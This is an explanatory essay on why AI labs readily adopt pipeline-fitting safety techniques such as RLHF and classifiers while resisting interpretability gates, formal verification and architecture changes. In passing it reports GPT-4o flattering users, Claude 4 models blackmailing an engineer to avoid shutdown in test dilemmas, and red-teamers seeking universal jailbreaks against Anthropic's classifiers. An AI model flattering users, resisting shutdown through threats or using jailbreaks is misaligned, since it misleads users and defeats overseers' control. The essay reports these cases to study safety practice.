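# Why AI labs adopt safety techniques that fit their pipelines and are slow to adopt disruptive ones

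## What does it mean for a safety technique to fit a lab's pipeline or disrupt it?

AI safety techniques are methods for making an AI model less likely to cause harm, or for finding out beforehand whether it will. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have adopted some of these methods faster than others. They quickly began training models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and they added automatic filters to the finished products. They have moved more slowly on proposals to make a model's release depend on an examination of its inner workings, to require a mathematical proof that it meets a safety standard, or to redesign the underlying network to make it safer.

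One explanation comes from research on business. In many industries, established firms readily adopted inventions that suited the way they already worked and neglected those that did not, even when they had the money and engineers to pursue both. If AI labs behave the same way, the protections a model gets depend partly on how convenient they are to install. A simpler explanation is that the techniques labs are slow to adopt may not work well enough yet, in which case a careful lab would also wait. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of inconvenience that doesn't depend on which techniques labs ended up adopting. Management research provides most of such a measure, though its best-known theory needs some changes before it applies to safety.

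### From pretraining to serving

A lab's pipeline is the sequence of stages by which it makes and runs a model. Engineers first choose the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections in the neural network. During pretraining, the network processes an enormous collection of text and code, predicting each next fragment, while software adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to improve later predictions. A large pretraining run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so labs are reluctant to restart one. The resulting model can continue almost any passage of text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones.

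Post-training supplies those habits. The lab trains the model further on worked examples, problems with checkable answers, and people's preferences among its replies. This changes the weights but not the architecture, and a lab can do it several times on the same pretrained model.

In practice, evaluation overlaps with post-training. Staff test what the model can do and how dangerous it might be, and testers try to provoke it into bad behaviour. A small group of senior people then usually decides whether to release it, considering both the test results and competitors. The last stage, serving, continues for as long as the product exists. The lab runs the model in data centres, and software around the model logs and screens customer traffic. Unlike at earlier stages, the lab can send a new version to a small share of users and withdraw it the same afternoon.

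The five techniques enter the pipeline at different points. Preference fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model on judgements of which of two answers is better, is part of post-training; its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers, runs during serving. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. If a lab used it as a release gate, a test with a stated threshold that a model must pass before deployment, it would come between evaluation and release. Formal verification, a computer-checkable mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification, would produce its result at the same point. But somebody has to write the specification first, and may have to build a model simple enough to prove things about,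 so the work starts at the beginning of the pipeline. A change of architecture comes before pretraining and affects every later stage.

### Sustaining and disruptive innovation

*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), a history of the theory, recounts what Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, found when he studied makers of computer disk drives. Established makers tended to bring a new drive to market and keep their position when it held more data or recorded it more densely, which customers had always wanted. But when a new drive was small, light and rugged but no better on the old measures, newcomers led and the established makers languished or failed. The difference depended on whether a firm's existing customers had a use for the improvement, not on how technically difficult it was.

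Christensen used the term "sustaining innovation" for an improvement in what a firm's main customers already value. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) gives the fifth blade in a razor as an example, and says such improvements "can be incremental advances or major breakthroughs". Incumbents usually win contests over both kinds because they have more resources than newcomers and more at stake, according to *Foundations for Growth*, by Christensen and his co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review. A safety technique could therefore require years of new science and still be sustaining rather than disruptive, provided it makes the model better for the people who already pay for it.

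A disruptive innovation, in the narrow sense, starts out worse than the established product by the usual measures. Incumbents overlook its first buyers, who are either customers at the low end of the market willing to settle for something cheaper and good enough, or people who were not buying at all. In the 1970s Xerox sold expensive photocopiers to large corporations, while school librarians and bowling-league operators made do with carbon paper. The makers of personal copiers sold to these smaller customers first and then moved upmarket. Disruption is complete when mainstream customers switch. Christensen and colleagues argue in the 2015 article that Uber did not disrupt the taxi business by this standard, because it began with people who already hired taxis and offered them a service that many thought better.

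Christensen gives two reasons why a well-run firm would ignore the librarians. The first, which he and Joseph Bower argued in 1996, is that a firm depends on outsiders, above all its customers, for the resources it needs to survive, and their interests tightly limit how far it can change direction. The second is that middle managers choose which ideas to put before senior management, and *Foundations for Growth* describes them as reluctant to risk their reputation for good judgement on a product without an assured market. Interviews with disk-drive managers showed that projects with high margins and identifiable customers got the funding even where senior managers had explicitly asked for the other kind, so an innovation can go unfunded without anyone opposing it.

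Christensen also divided an organisation's capabilities into its resources, its processes and its values, meaning the priorities staff use to decide what deserves effort. The Christensen Institute's *Business models and the levels of change* (2024) ranks changes by which of these they alter. Replacing one resource with another, such as updating a school curriculum or adopting new medical software, is easiest. Introducing a new process, such as moving from building cars one at a time to an assembly line, requires a team whose members leave their usual departments and work out a new routine together. Changing priorities is hardest, because an organisation cannot sustain a change that conflicts with what its customers, funders and partners have taught it to value. The institute therefore recommends either finding different customers, funders and partners or setting up a separate unit with its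 own business model.

Whether an innovation is disruptive depends on the firm. The internet helped catalogue retailers earn money the way they already did, but it undercut department stores. Firms can also keep an innovation from being disruptive by forcing it into their existing business. In the 1950s, the American electronics company RCA did this with the new transistor, using it in the markets the company already served with vacuum tubes. Sony used the same device disruptively, selling transistor radios to teenagers who had not owned a radio before.

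### What carries over to safety

Most of this theory is about products competing for buyers, and a safety technique is seldom a product. Safety techniques have no separate low-end market in which to mature, so the parts of the theory about a newcomer gaining a foothold, improving and displacing the incumbent don't apply. For example, no start-up sells a crude, cheap form of interpretability to undemanding users, improves it each year and eventually takes OpenAI's customers. A firm that sold small, provable models to makers of medical devices and grew from there might be an exception. But the disruptive product would then be the firm's model, which would still leave open which techniques an established lab adopts for its own models.

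The account of how firms allocate resources applies better to AI labs. A lab's paying customers want models that are capable, fast, cheap and pleasant to use. A technique that makes a model more helpful, or keeps it from embarrassing a corporate client, serves them directly. A technique that delays a model for three months of further study serves the public, regulators or people who will live with later models, and these groups don't provide the lab's current revenue. If existing customers influence labs as they influenced disk-drive makers, the second kind of technique will lose out on staff and computing power without anyone at the lab deciding that safety is unimportant.

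For AI labs, the useful distinction concerns a technique's effect on the pipeline rather than the market. A fitting safety technique is one that a lab can add to one stage of its pipeline without redoing the others or changing who decides a release. A disruptive technique makes the lab redo earlier stages, lowers the value of skills or tools it already has, or changes who can stop a release. This differs from Christensen's sense of "disruptive", and he could fairly object to it, since the 2015 article criticizes using the word for any situation in which an industry is shaken up.

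### Lost skills and rearranged parts

Two other ideas from the study of innovation come closer to the pipeline, because neither depends on a neglected group of buyers.

Tushman and Anderson argued in 1986 that industries go through periods of small improvements interrupted by technological breakthroughs. AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, compares this pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change in bursts. A breakthrough can enhance existing firms' competence by making what they know more valuable, or destroy it by making their expertise obsolete. On this view, a firm resists breakthroughs that destroy its competence because its people and equipment are suited to the old way of working.

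Christensen and Bower disputed Tushman and Anderson's conclusion in a footnote quoted by Danneels in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, a 2004 critique. They had observed that established firms often led their industries into competence-destroying technologies, at great cost, when existing customers needed the result. Tushman and Anderson's view implies that an AI lab will be slow to adopt any technique that makes its engineers' knowledge obsolete, whereas Christensen and Bower's implies that the lab will adopt the technique despite that loss as soon as big customers insist on it. Both could be partly true, since a firm may resist making its skills obsolete until someone gives it enough reason to accept the loss.

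*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) examines the stranger case of firms defeated by changes that looked minor. Xerox invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, competitors brought out smaller, more reliable copiers that needed little new science, and Xerox took almost eight years to respond and lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company spent years trailing Sony, which made its radios under licence from RCA.

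Their explanation distinguishes component knowledge, which concerns the parts of a product and the design idea behind each, from architectural knowledge, which concerns how the parts work together. Henderson and Clark illustrate the difference with a room fan. For a firm that makes large ceiling fans, a better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental innovation, because it improves a part without changing how the parts work together. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation, because it brings in compressors and refrigerants and changes both the parts and the connections between them. A modular innovation replaces the idea behind a part but keeps the connections, as when a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone. An architectural innovation changes the connections but keeps the ideas behind the parts. A portable fan, for example, has a blade, a motor and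 controls like the ceiling fan, but size, weight and airflow now affect one another in ways that the ceiling-fan maker never had to consider.

Architectural innovations surprise good firms because of habit. Early in a technology's life, firms try many arrangements; the first cars ran on petrol, steam or electricity, and some had tillers. Once one arrangement wins general acceptance and becomes what Henderson and Clark call a dominant design, engineers stop reconsidering it. The firm's knowledge of how the parts connect becomes embedded in its procedures, its channels of communication and its sense of which information matters, and people stop examining it. A radical innovation is easy to recognize, but an architectural one leaves most of what the firm knows useful while making some of it a handicap, and people inside the firm have trouble telling which is which.

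"Architecture" here means the layout of a product, not the layout of a neural network. A lab can change its network's architecture without rearranging its pipeline, or the reverse. An interpretability release gate would rearrange the pipeline but keep the network, because it would connect the existing research team to the existing release decision in a new way. Henderson and Clark warn that their categories are matters of degree, which is also true when they are applied to safety techniques.

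### A test against 77 cases

Christensen's theory became famous well before anyone checked it systematically. King and Baatartogtokh did so in 2015 in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They took all 77 examples of disruption from Christensen's first two books on the subject and consulted one or more experts on each, many of them historians or business professors. They promised the experts anonymity and did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of each conversation. King later explained in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that they used Christensen's own cases because he had insisted that only comparison with numerous historical cases could test the theory. The sample is not random, but any bias would probably favour his theory.

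The theory, as they read it, sets four conditions: incumbents are improving their products along a path of sustaining innovation, the improvements overshoot what customers need, the incumbents are able to respond to the newcomer but don't, and they flounder as a result. Experts doubted the first condition in 24 of the 77 cases (31%). Local butchers, for example, had not changed their tools in decades when the big meatpackers displaced them. The overshoot condition failed in 60 cases (78%). Asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before endoscopy arrived, one physician wondered what that would look like: "too little risk of death?" In 30 cases (39%), the incumbents could not have responded. Sawmills, for example, did not know how to make plastics. In 29 cases (38%), the incumbents did not flounder. Only seven cases (9%) met all four conditions.

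The experts' alternatives to the theory are also relevant to AI labs. One, who directed a research programme on corporate strategy, said that firms with the skills to adopt a disruptive innovation tended to do so, while weaker firms tended to make what they could from a declining market. "On average," he said, "managers make the right choices." An airline expert thought the old carriers had been held back by their fleets, staff and airport gates, not by a failure of understanding. Some supposedly disruptive technologies never became good enough. Christensen and a co-author predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would disrupt radiation imaging, but the older methods pulled ahead. In each of these examples, an observer could have mistaken a sound decision for inertia, and the same mistake is possible with a lab that declines to let interpretability results block a release.

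Christensen replied to these criticisms, more convincingly on some points than on others. In the 2018 review, Christensen and colleagues distinguish an exception to a theory from an anomaly. An aeroplane in flight is an exception to the rule that things fall, but it does not refute gravity, because its wings counteract it. They treat Hewlett-Packard as a similar exception because the company, which led the market in laser printers, had to set up an independent unit to lead in disruptive ink-jet printers, as the theory recommends. The review also cites forecasts. In a 2004 book, Christensen and two co-authors predicted outcomes for six industries and got four right. The consultant Michael Raynor used the theory to classify 48 ventures that Intel had funded, without knowing their fates, and predicted survival better than chance. Business students also became better at picking survivors after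 basic instruction in the theory, though the review concedes that the sample was small and that survival is a crude measure of market leadership. The review also cites Ezra Zuckerman's suggestion that the theory does not need overshoot. Dropping it would remove the condition that failed most often.

The Hewlett-Packard argument is fair, since anyone can check whether a firm set up a separate unit. But a theory with many such ways to explain away failures becomes hard to test, so getting four out of six right does not settle the matter. King objects that Christensen first used the theory to disparage the iPhone's prospects and then, when it succeeded, called it disruptive to personal computers rather than to other phones. Eleven years before the 77-case test, Danneels had raised the related worry that Christensen gave no clear criteria for recognising a disruptive technology and studied only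 ones that had succeeded, leaving out failures such as Iridium, a satellite telephone system.

King and Baatartogtokh thought the theory worth keeping, and advised managers to treat it as a warning about short-sightedness rather than a prediction of what the average firm will do. That is about as far as the theory can be applied to AI labs. Christensen's mechanism, in which existing customers influence where a firm puts its money and attention, is plausible and worth looking for. But the record doesn't justify inferring from a lab's neglect of a technique that the technique deserved more attention.

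### Four questions to ask of a technique

To answer Danneels's complaint, a usable test needs criteria that an observer can apply before knowing how a technique fared. Four questions provide most of these criteria, and each draws on a different part of the literature.

How disruptive a safety technique is depends on which stages of the pipeline the lab must redo, which skills lose value, and who gains power over a release. The first criterion follows Henderson and Clark, for whom the difficult changes are those that disturb the connections between parts. The second applies Tushman and Anderson's question about skills to engineers and their tools. On the third, a technique that gives new people a veto changes the organisation's priorities, the deepest level in the Christensen Institute's ranking, because a veto matters only when it overrides what the lab would otherwise have done.

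Finally, a technique fits more easily if the lab can try it on a small share of traffic and withdraw it. Christensen and colleagues note in the 2015 article that fully replacing an old business model may take decades, because another year of profit from the old model always looks better than writing off the assets all at once. A lab doesn't face that choice with a technique it can switch on for one user in a hundred and switch off if customers are annoyed.

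| Technique | Which stages must the lab redo? | Which skills lose value? | Who gains power over a release? | Can the lab try it on a little traffic and withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference fine-tuning | None; it adds a step to post-training | Hardly any | Nobody new | Yes; the lab can go back to the previous version |
| Classifiers | None; they run beside the model at serving | Hardly any | Nobody new, though whoever sets the threshold decides what users see | Yes, and more easily than any other technique here |
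| Interpretability as a release gate | None if the model passes; post-training or even pretraining if it fails | Few, but tests of outward behaviour lose the last word | Interpretability researchers, or whoever sets the threshold | The tools, yes; the veto, no |
| Formal verification | Potentially all, from a written specification and a provable design onwards | Much of the craft of testing by trial and attack | Whoever writes the specification | Only on small components, not on a whole frontier model |
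| Architecture changes for safety | Pretraining and everything after it | Training recipes and serving software built around the current design | Nobody new | On small models, yes; at full scale the lab pays for pretraining before it can try anything |

Preference fine-tuning and classifiers fit on every count. The other three techniques are disruptive for different reasons. An interpretability gate requires few new skills and, as long as models pass, no repeated work. It is disruptive almost entirely because it can block a release, and a lab can't try that out on one per cent of its users. A new architecture leaves the release decision where it was, but the lab has to spend computing time and discard know-how. Formal verification fits poorly on all four questions.

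These differences make the pattern testable. If the veto holds interpretability back, we would expect labs to use interpretability freely where its results are only advisory and to stop where they would be binding. If cost and lost skills hold back new architectures, we would expect labs to accept both when a new design also makes models faster or cheaper, because customers want that, but rarely for a safety benefit alone. Formal verification is the least informative of the three, because labs would behave in much the same way whether they found it disruptive or impossible.

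The table rates each technique in a particular use because fit can depend on the use, as it did with the transistor. Interpretability research can also produce an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. A probe that screens traffic during serving fits the pipeline about as well as an ordinary classifier does. If the same probe were used to decide whether to release a model, most of the answers in the table would change.

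A "disruptive" entry doesn't count in a technique's favour either. The four questions measure how much trouble a technique would cause a lab. They don't measure whether it works, which needs separate evidence. According to Shaz Ansari of Cambridge Judge Business School and two colleagues, one of the continuing controversies over Christensen's theory is a bias towards assuming that newer, more innovative things are better. Safety researchers can be similarly tempted to assume that the technique that would change a lab most would also protect people most.

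### Stages of uptake

Saying that a lab "adopted" a safety technique blurs the difference between funding it and being willing to change procedures for it, and these can move in opposite directions. Kapoor and Klueter's 2015 study, described in the 2018 review, examined how established drug companies pursued monoclonal antibodies and gene therapy. The companies invested in the research, but often no product followed because the new treatments did not fit the way they made money. Someone counting their laboratories and publications would have thought them enthusiastic. Clark Gilbert found something similar at newspapers facing digital media, where a sense of threat loosened budgets but made routines more rigid.

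A lab's uptake of a safety technique can be divided into four stages. In the first, the lab studies the technique, as usually shown by published papers or a named research team. In the second, staff use it to assess real models that the lab means to release. Evidence of this use can be found in the system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests. Training methods and filters, such as preference fine-tuning and classifiers, don't assess models, so they reach the second stage when the lab routinely uses them in released models. In the third, the lab's policy requires the technique, typically in its safety framework, the published statement of which dangers it tests for and which protections it then applies. In the fourth, the technique can stop a release because the lab has stated a result that would hold a model back and someone has the authority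 to act on it.

The difference between the last two is easy to miss in a lab's documents. A policy may require staff to run an interpretability study on every new model without saying which findings would block its release. Such a rule ensures that someone does the study, but it doesn't limit what the people who decide on the release can do.

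## Why did preference fine-tuning spread so quickly?

Preference fine-tuning helped solve a problem that was obvious to anyone who tried a pretrained language model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, was prompted before any post-training with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

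Preference fine-tuning spread quickly in large part because customers would pay for models trained with it and had little use for models without it. It also cost little compared with pretraining, and researchers soon reduced that cost further.

### How the method works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 pretrained model, into a family of models called InstructGPT. As a first step, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

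The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

The engineers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small across all the pairs:

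loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the reward for the answer the contractor preferred and r₂ is the reward for the other one. The logarithm is natural, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1.0), or about 73%, to the contractor's actual choice, and the loss is about 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.31, and training would push harder to raise r₁ relative to r₂. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give a loss of about 0.31.

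The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is an imperfect copy of the contractors' judgement, so a language model trained hard against it can learn to write answers that score well but that no contractor would have liked. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting from the model trained on the demonstrations. The penalty is a constant, β, times the natural logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. If β were 0.1 and training had made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty would lower its reward by about 0.23.

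### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Five years earlier, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind had applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots, not chatbots, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The team had a safety problem in mind. Nobody knows how to write a formula for many of the things people want, and a system trained on a rough formula may satisfy it without doing what people want. The team showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Most answers took three to five seconds. With about an hour of this feedback, the algorithm taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and across the experiments people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

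Researchers then tried the method on language, first to continue text in a chosen style and to write summaries. OpenAI later applied it to the range of requests its customers made, training InstructGPT without changing GPT-3's architecture. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions.

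Preference fine-tuning took little computing power compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured both in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a thousand trillion calculations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60, less than 2% of the pretraining figure. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a bigger model.

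At first the method also lowered the model's scores on standard tests of reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings to sentences and translating French. The researchers called this an alignment tax, meaning performance lost in making a model behave as intended, and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text back in during reinforcement learning. The model then overtook GPT-3 on the sentence-endings test, though it still trailed on translation and two reading tests. Raising the drift penalty instead worked less well.

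OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lambert credits RLHF with making its success possible and says the method accounted for much of the interest in post-training in early 2023.

### Cheaper variants

Two costs remained: the human labels and the machinery of reinforcement learning. Researchers reduced each of them within about a year of InstructGPT.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reduced the need for human labels. RLHF typically needed tens of thousands of them, and a lab that changed its mind about what it wanted had to collect more. The Anthropic team kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with about ten principles written in ordinary English. A model drafted answers to provocative requests, criticised each draft against one of the principles and rewrote it, and the team trained a model on the rewrites. In the second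 stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and the team used those choices to train the reward model. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels. It was also less evasive, because the earlier labellers had rewarded models for dodging awkward questions.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They began from a known mathematical result. For any reward r and drift penalty β, the best possible trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Run backwards, that formula gives the reward in terms of the model:

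r = β log(new probability ÷ original probability) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

The reward loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the term they share cancels. Engineers can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the loss and train directly on the preference pairs. They don't need to train a reward model, or generate and score new answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method matched or beat the older procedure at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

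These changes made an already convenient technique even more convenient. A developer can now borrow almost everything the technique requires. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, describes an RLHF stage that uses public prompts, someone else's open reward model and no new human labels. The recipe keeps reinforcement learning, however, so that the reward applies to the model's own answers instead of a fixed set of pairs.

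### How quick was it?

Preference fine-tuning spread quickly only after the labs had a product that needed it and evidence that it worked. More than five years passed between the Atari paper and ChatGPT, which is slow by the standards of AI, but for about half of that time, until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, there was no general-purpose language model worth selling. By the time OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, customers were already using earlier versions of the InstructGPT models. By the end of that year, Anthropic and DeepMind had also trained conversational models on human feedback.

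The method was not simple to set up either. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure", and OpenAI had to create a labelling operation. It tested whether applicants could spot harmful text, trained the ones it hired, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. An industry of outside firms now sells this kind of work. A labelling operation is a new process, which the Christensen Institute ranks as harder to introduce than a new resource.

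The four questions used earlier to rate techniques don't cover what a lab has to build. Labs built a substantial new operation for preference fine-tuning, so inconvenience alone didn't stop them. It probably helped that the operation was staffed largely by contractors, worked alongside the existing teams, and took nothing away from anyone.

### Was it adopted for safety?

Labs may have adopted preference fine-tuning because it made their models more useful, in which case its spread is weak evidence of their appetite for safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses RLHF as its example of a technique that began as safety research and also made models more helpful.

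InstructGPT supports the objection. When a request was potentially harmful, OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first in the training data, although they put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The models did become more truthful, and on tasks such as summarising a given text they made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But they produced less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked them to be respectful, and they produced more when it asked them to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that in most cases they did what the user told them, even if it could cause harm.

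Anthropic's early work is evidence that usefulness was not the only motive. Anthropic trained its assistant for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and the resulting model often refused to discuss controversial subjects. A lab that cared only about usefulness would have skipped the harmlessness training. But a model that insults people is also bad for business, and Delaney and colleagues list fewer embarrassing incidents among the commercial reasons to use RLHF.

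The objection is mostly right. Preference fine-tuning improved what paying customers already valued, which made it a sustaining innovation in Christensen's terms. It also fit the pipeline, and it worked. Because all three were true, we can't tell from its history which one mattered. A better test would be a technique that fits the pipeline but that customers would rather not have.

### When users reward flattery

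People like to be agreed with, so training a model on what they approve of predictably encourages what researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model endorses a user's belief or flatters the user when it ought to disagree.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and had changed memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy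 in check.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small share of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had researchers working on related problems. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update. This was Christensen's mechanism in a single decision, as the preferences of existing customers outweighed a concern that staff could not yet quantify.

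The same episode shows why a reversible technique is attractive. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The promise formally gave testers a power they had lacked in April.

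Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) later proved, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that under light training pressure sycophancy grows if the reward model scores answers that agree with a user's mistake higher, on average, than answers that correct it. They then took questions in which the user pressed a mistaken view, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they kept only the top-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of a model's answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Selecting for high reward therefore amplifies whatever leaning the reward model has, including a leaning towards the truth. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which would be another small addition to post-training but needs a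 reliable way to detect agreement.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that preference training was not always responsible for sycophancy. They tested 13 versions of openly available models, taken before, during and after post-training. Every pretrained model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Pretrained models seldom abandoned a correct answer because the user objected, but every post-trained model did. In the Tülu 3 family, this behavior was strongest after training on demonstrations, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at each stage. The main experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT, but they suggest that a lab could keep preference training and still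 get rid of much of the problem.

### Its place in 2026

In the February 2026 version of his book, Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training". The newest of the other pieces is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on the model's code. A program is faster, cheaper and harder to fool than a learned reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained this way instead of with RLHF, because every training prompt had an automatic check and the developers didn't want a reward model's errors to swamp the signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible and keeping learned rewards for open-ended helpfulness, which mostly can't be checked. Even for open-ended helpfulness, there is an alternative to human preferences.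 *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another model applies to each answer.

Labs now also use written statements of how a model should behave to guide training. OpenAI considers agreement with its Model Spec, a public document of this kind, among other things when it sets reward signals. Anthropic has gone further, after finding a limit to its older approach. Some of its Claude 4 models, placed in fictional dilemmas, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of RLHF data from ordinary chats. That had been enough for a chatbot but not for a model that uses software tools and acts without supervision.

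Showing the model examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas cut the rate of bad choices only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic now combines such documents with worked examples and a wider range of reinforcement learning tasks. The documents look like pretraining data, but engineers can add them after pretraining, so the lab doesn't have to repeat its most expensive stage.

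## How did classifiers and activation probes become standard safeguards?

Customers had good reason to want preference fine-tuning, but they have less reason to want a classifier. It occasionally refuses a harmless question, adds to the cost of every answer, and does nothing they notice when it works well. Classifiers are therefore a better test of what labs will accept for the sake of safety, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) calls separate classifiers on inputs and outputs "now standard for frontier models". Anthropic's early versions worked but were expensive, and researchers there and at Google DeepMind reduced the cost by using activation probes, a tool from interpretability research.

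### A guard outside the model

Software passes each user's request to the classifier, which scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the request. An output classifier does the same for the answer, but it has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to see words appear immediately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which the output classifier updates its score after every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The score predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if the score gets too high.

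The classifier has its own weights, and only text passes between it and the model. Engineers can therefore retrain the classifier, change its threshold or replace it without changing the model's weights.

Sharma and colleagues made this flexibility a design goal. They wrote a "constitution" for the classifiers, a list of rules in ordinary English, separate from the document describing Claude's character. For example, the rules for chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote sample requests and answers, some permitted and some forbidden, and the team trained the classifiers on them. The lab can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new samples.

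The threshold determines how much protection users get and how often the system refuses harmless requests. The team first limited how often the system could refuse harmless test questions, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

### Two generations at Anthropic

Anthropic wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field. These worried the company more than isolated tricks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. In tests of a prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found one. But the prototype was useless as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

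For the next version, the team built the classifiers from a smaller model, added many more examples of harmless requests and reset the thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve the model and raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. But in a week-long public trial in February 2025, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one of the 339 people who attacked a guarded model found a universal jailbreak.

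The 2025 paper presents these costs as evidence that the defence was practical. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) said the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Mrinank Sharma, the earlier paper's first author, wrote most of the later one. Despite the costs, Anthropic ran classifiers on live product traffic before it had a cheap version, and the research was part of the company's commitments under its own safety framework.

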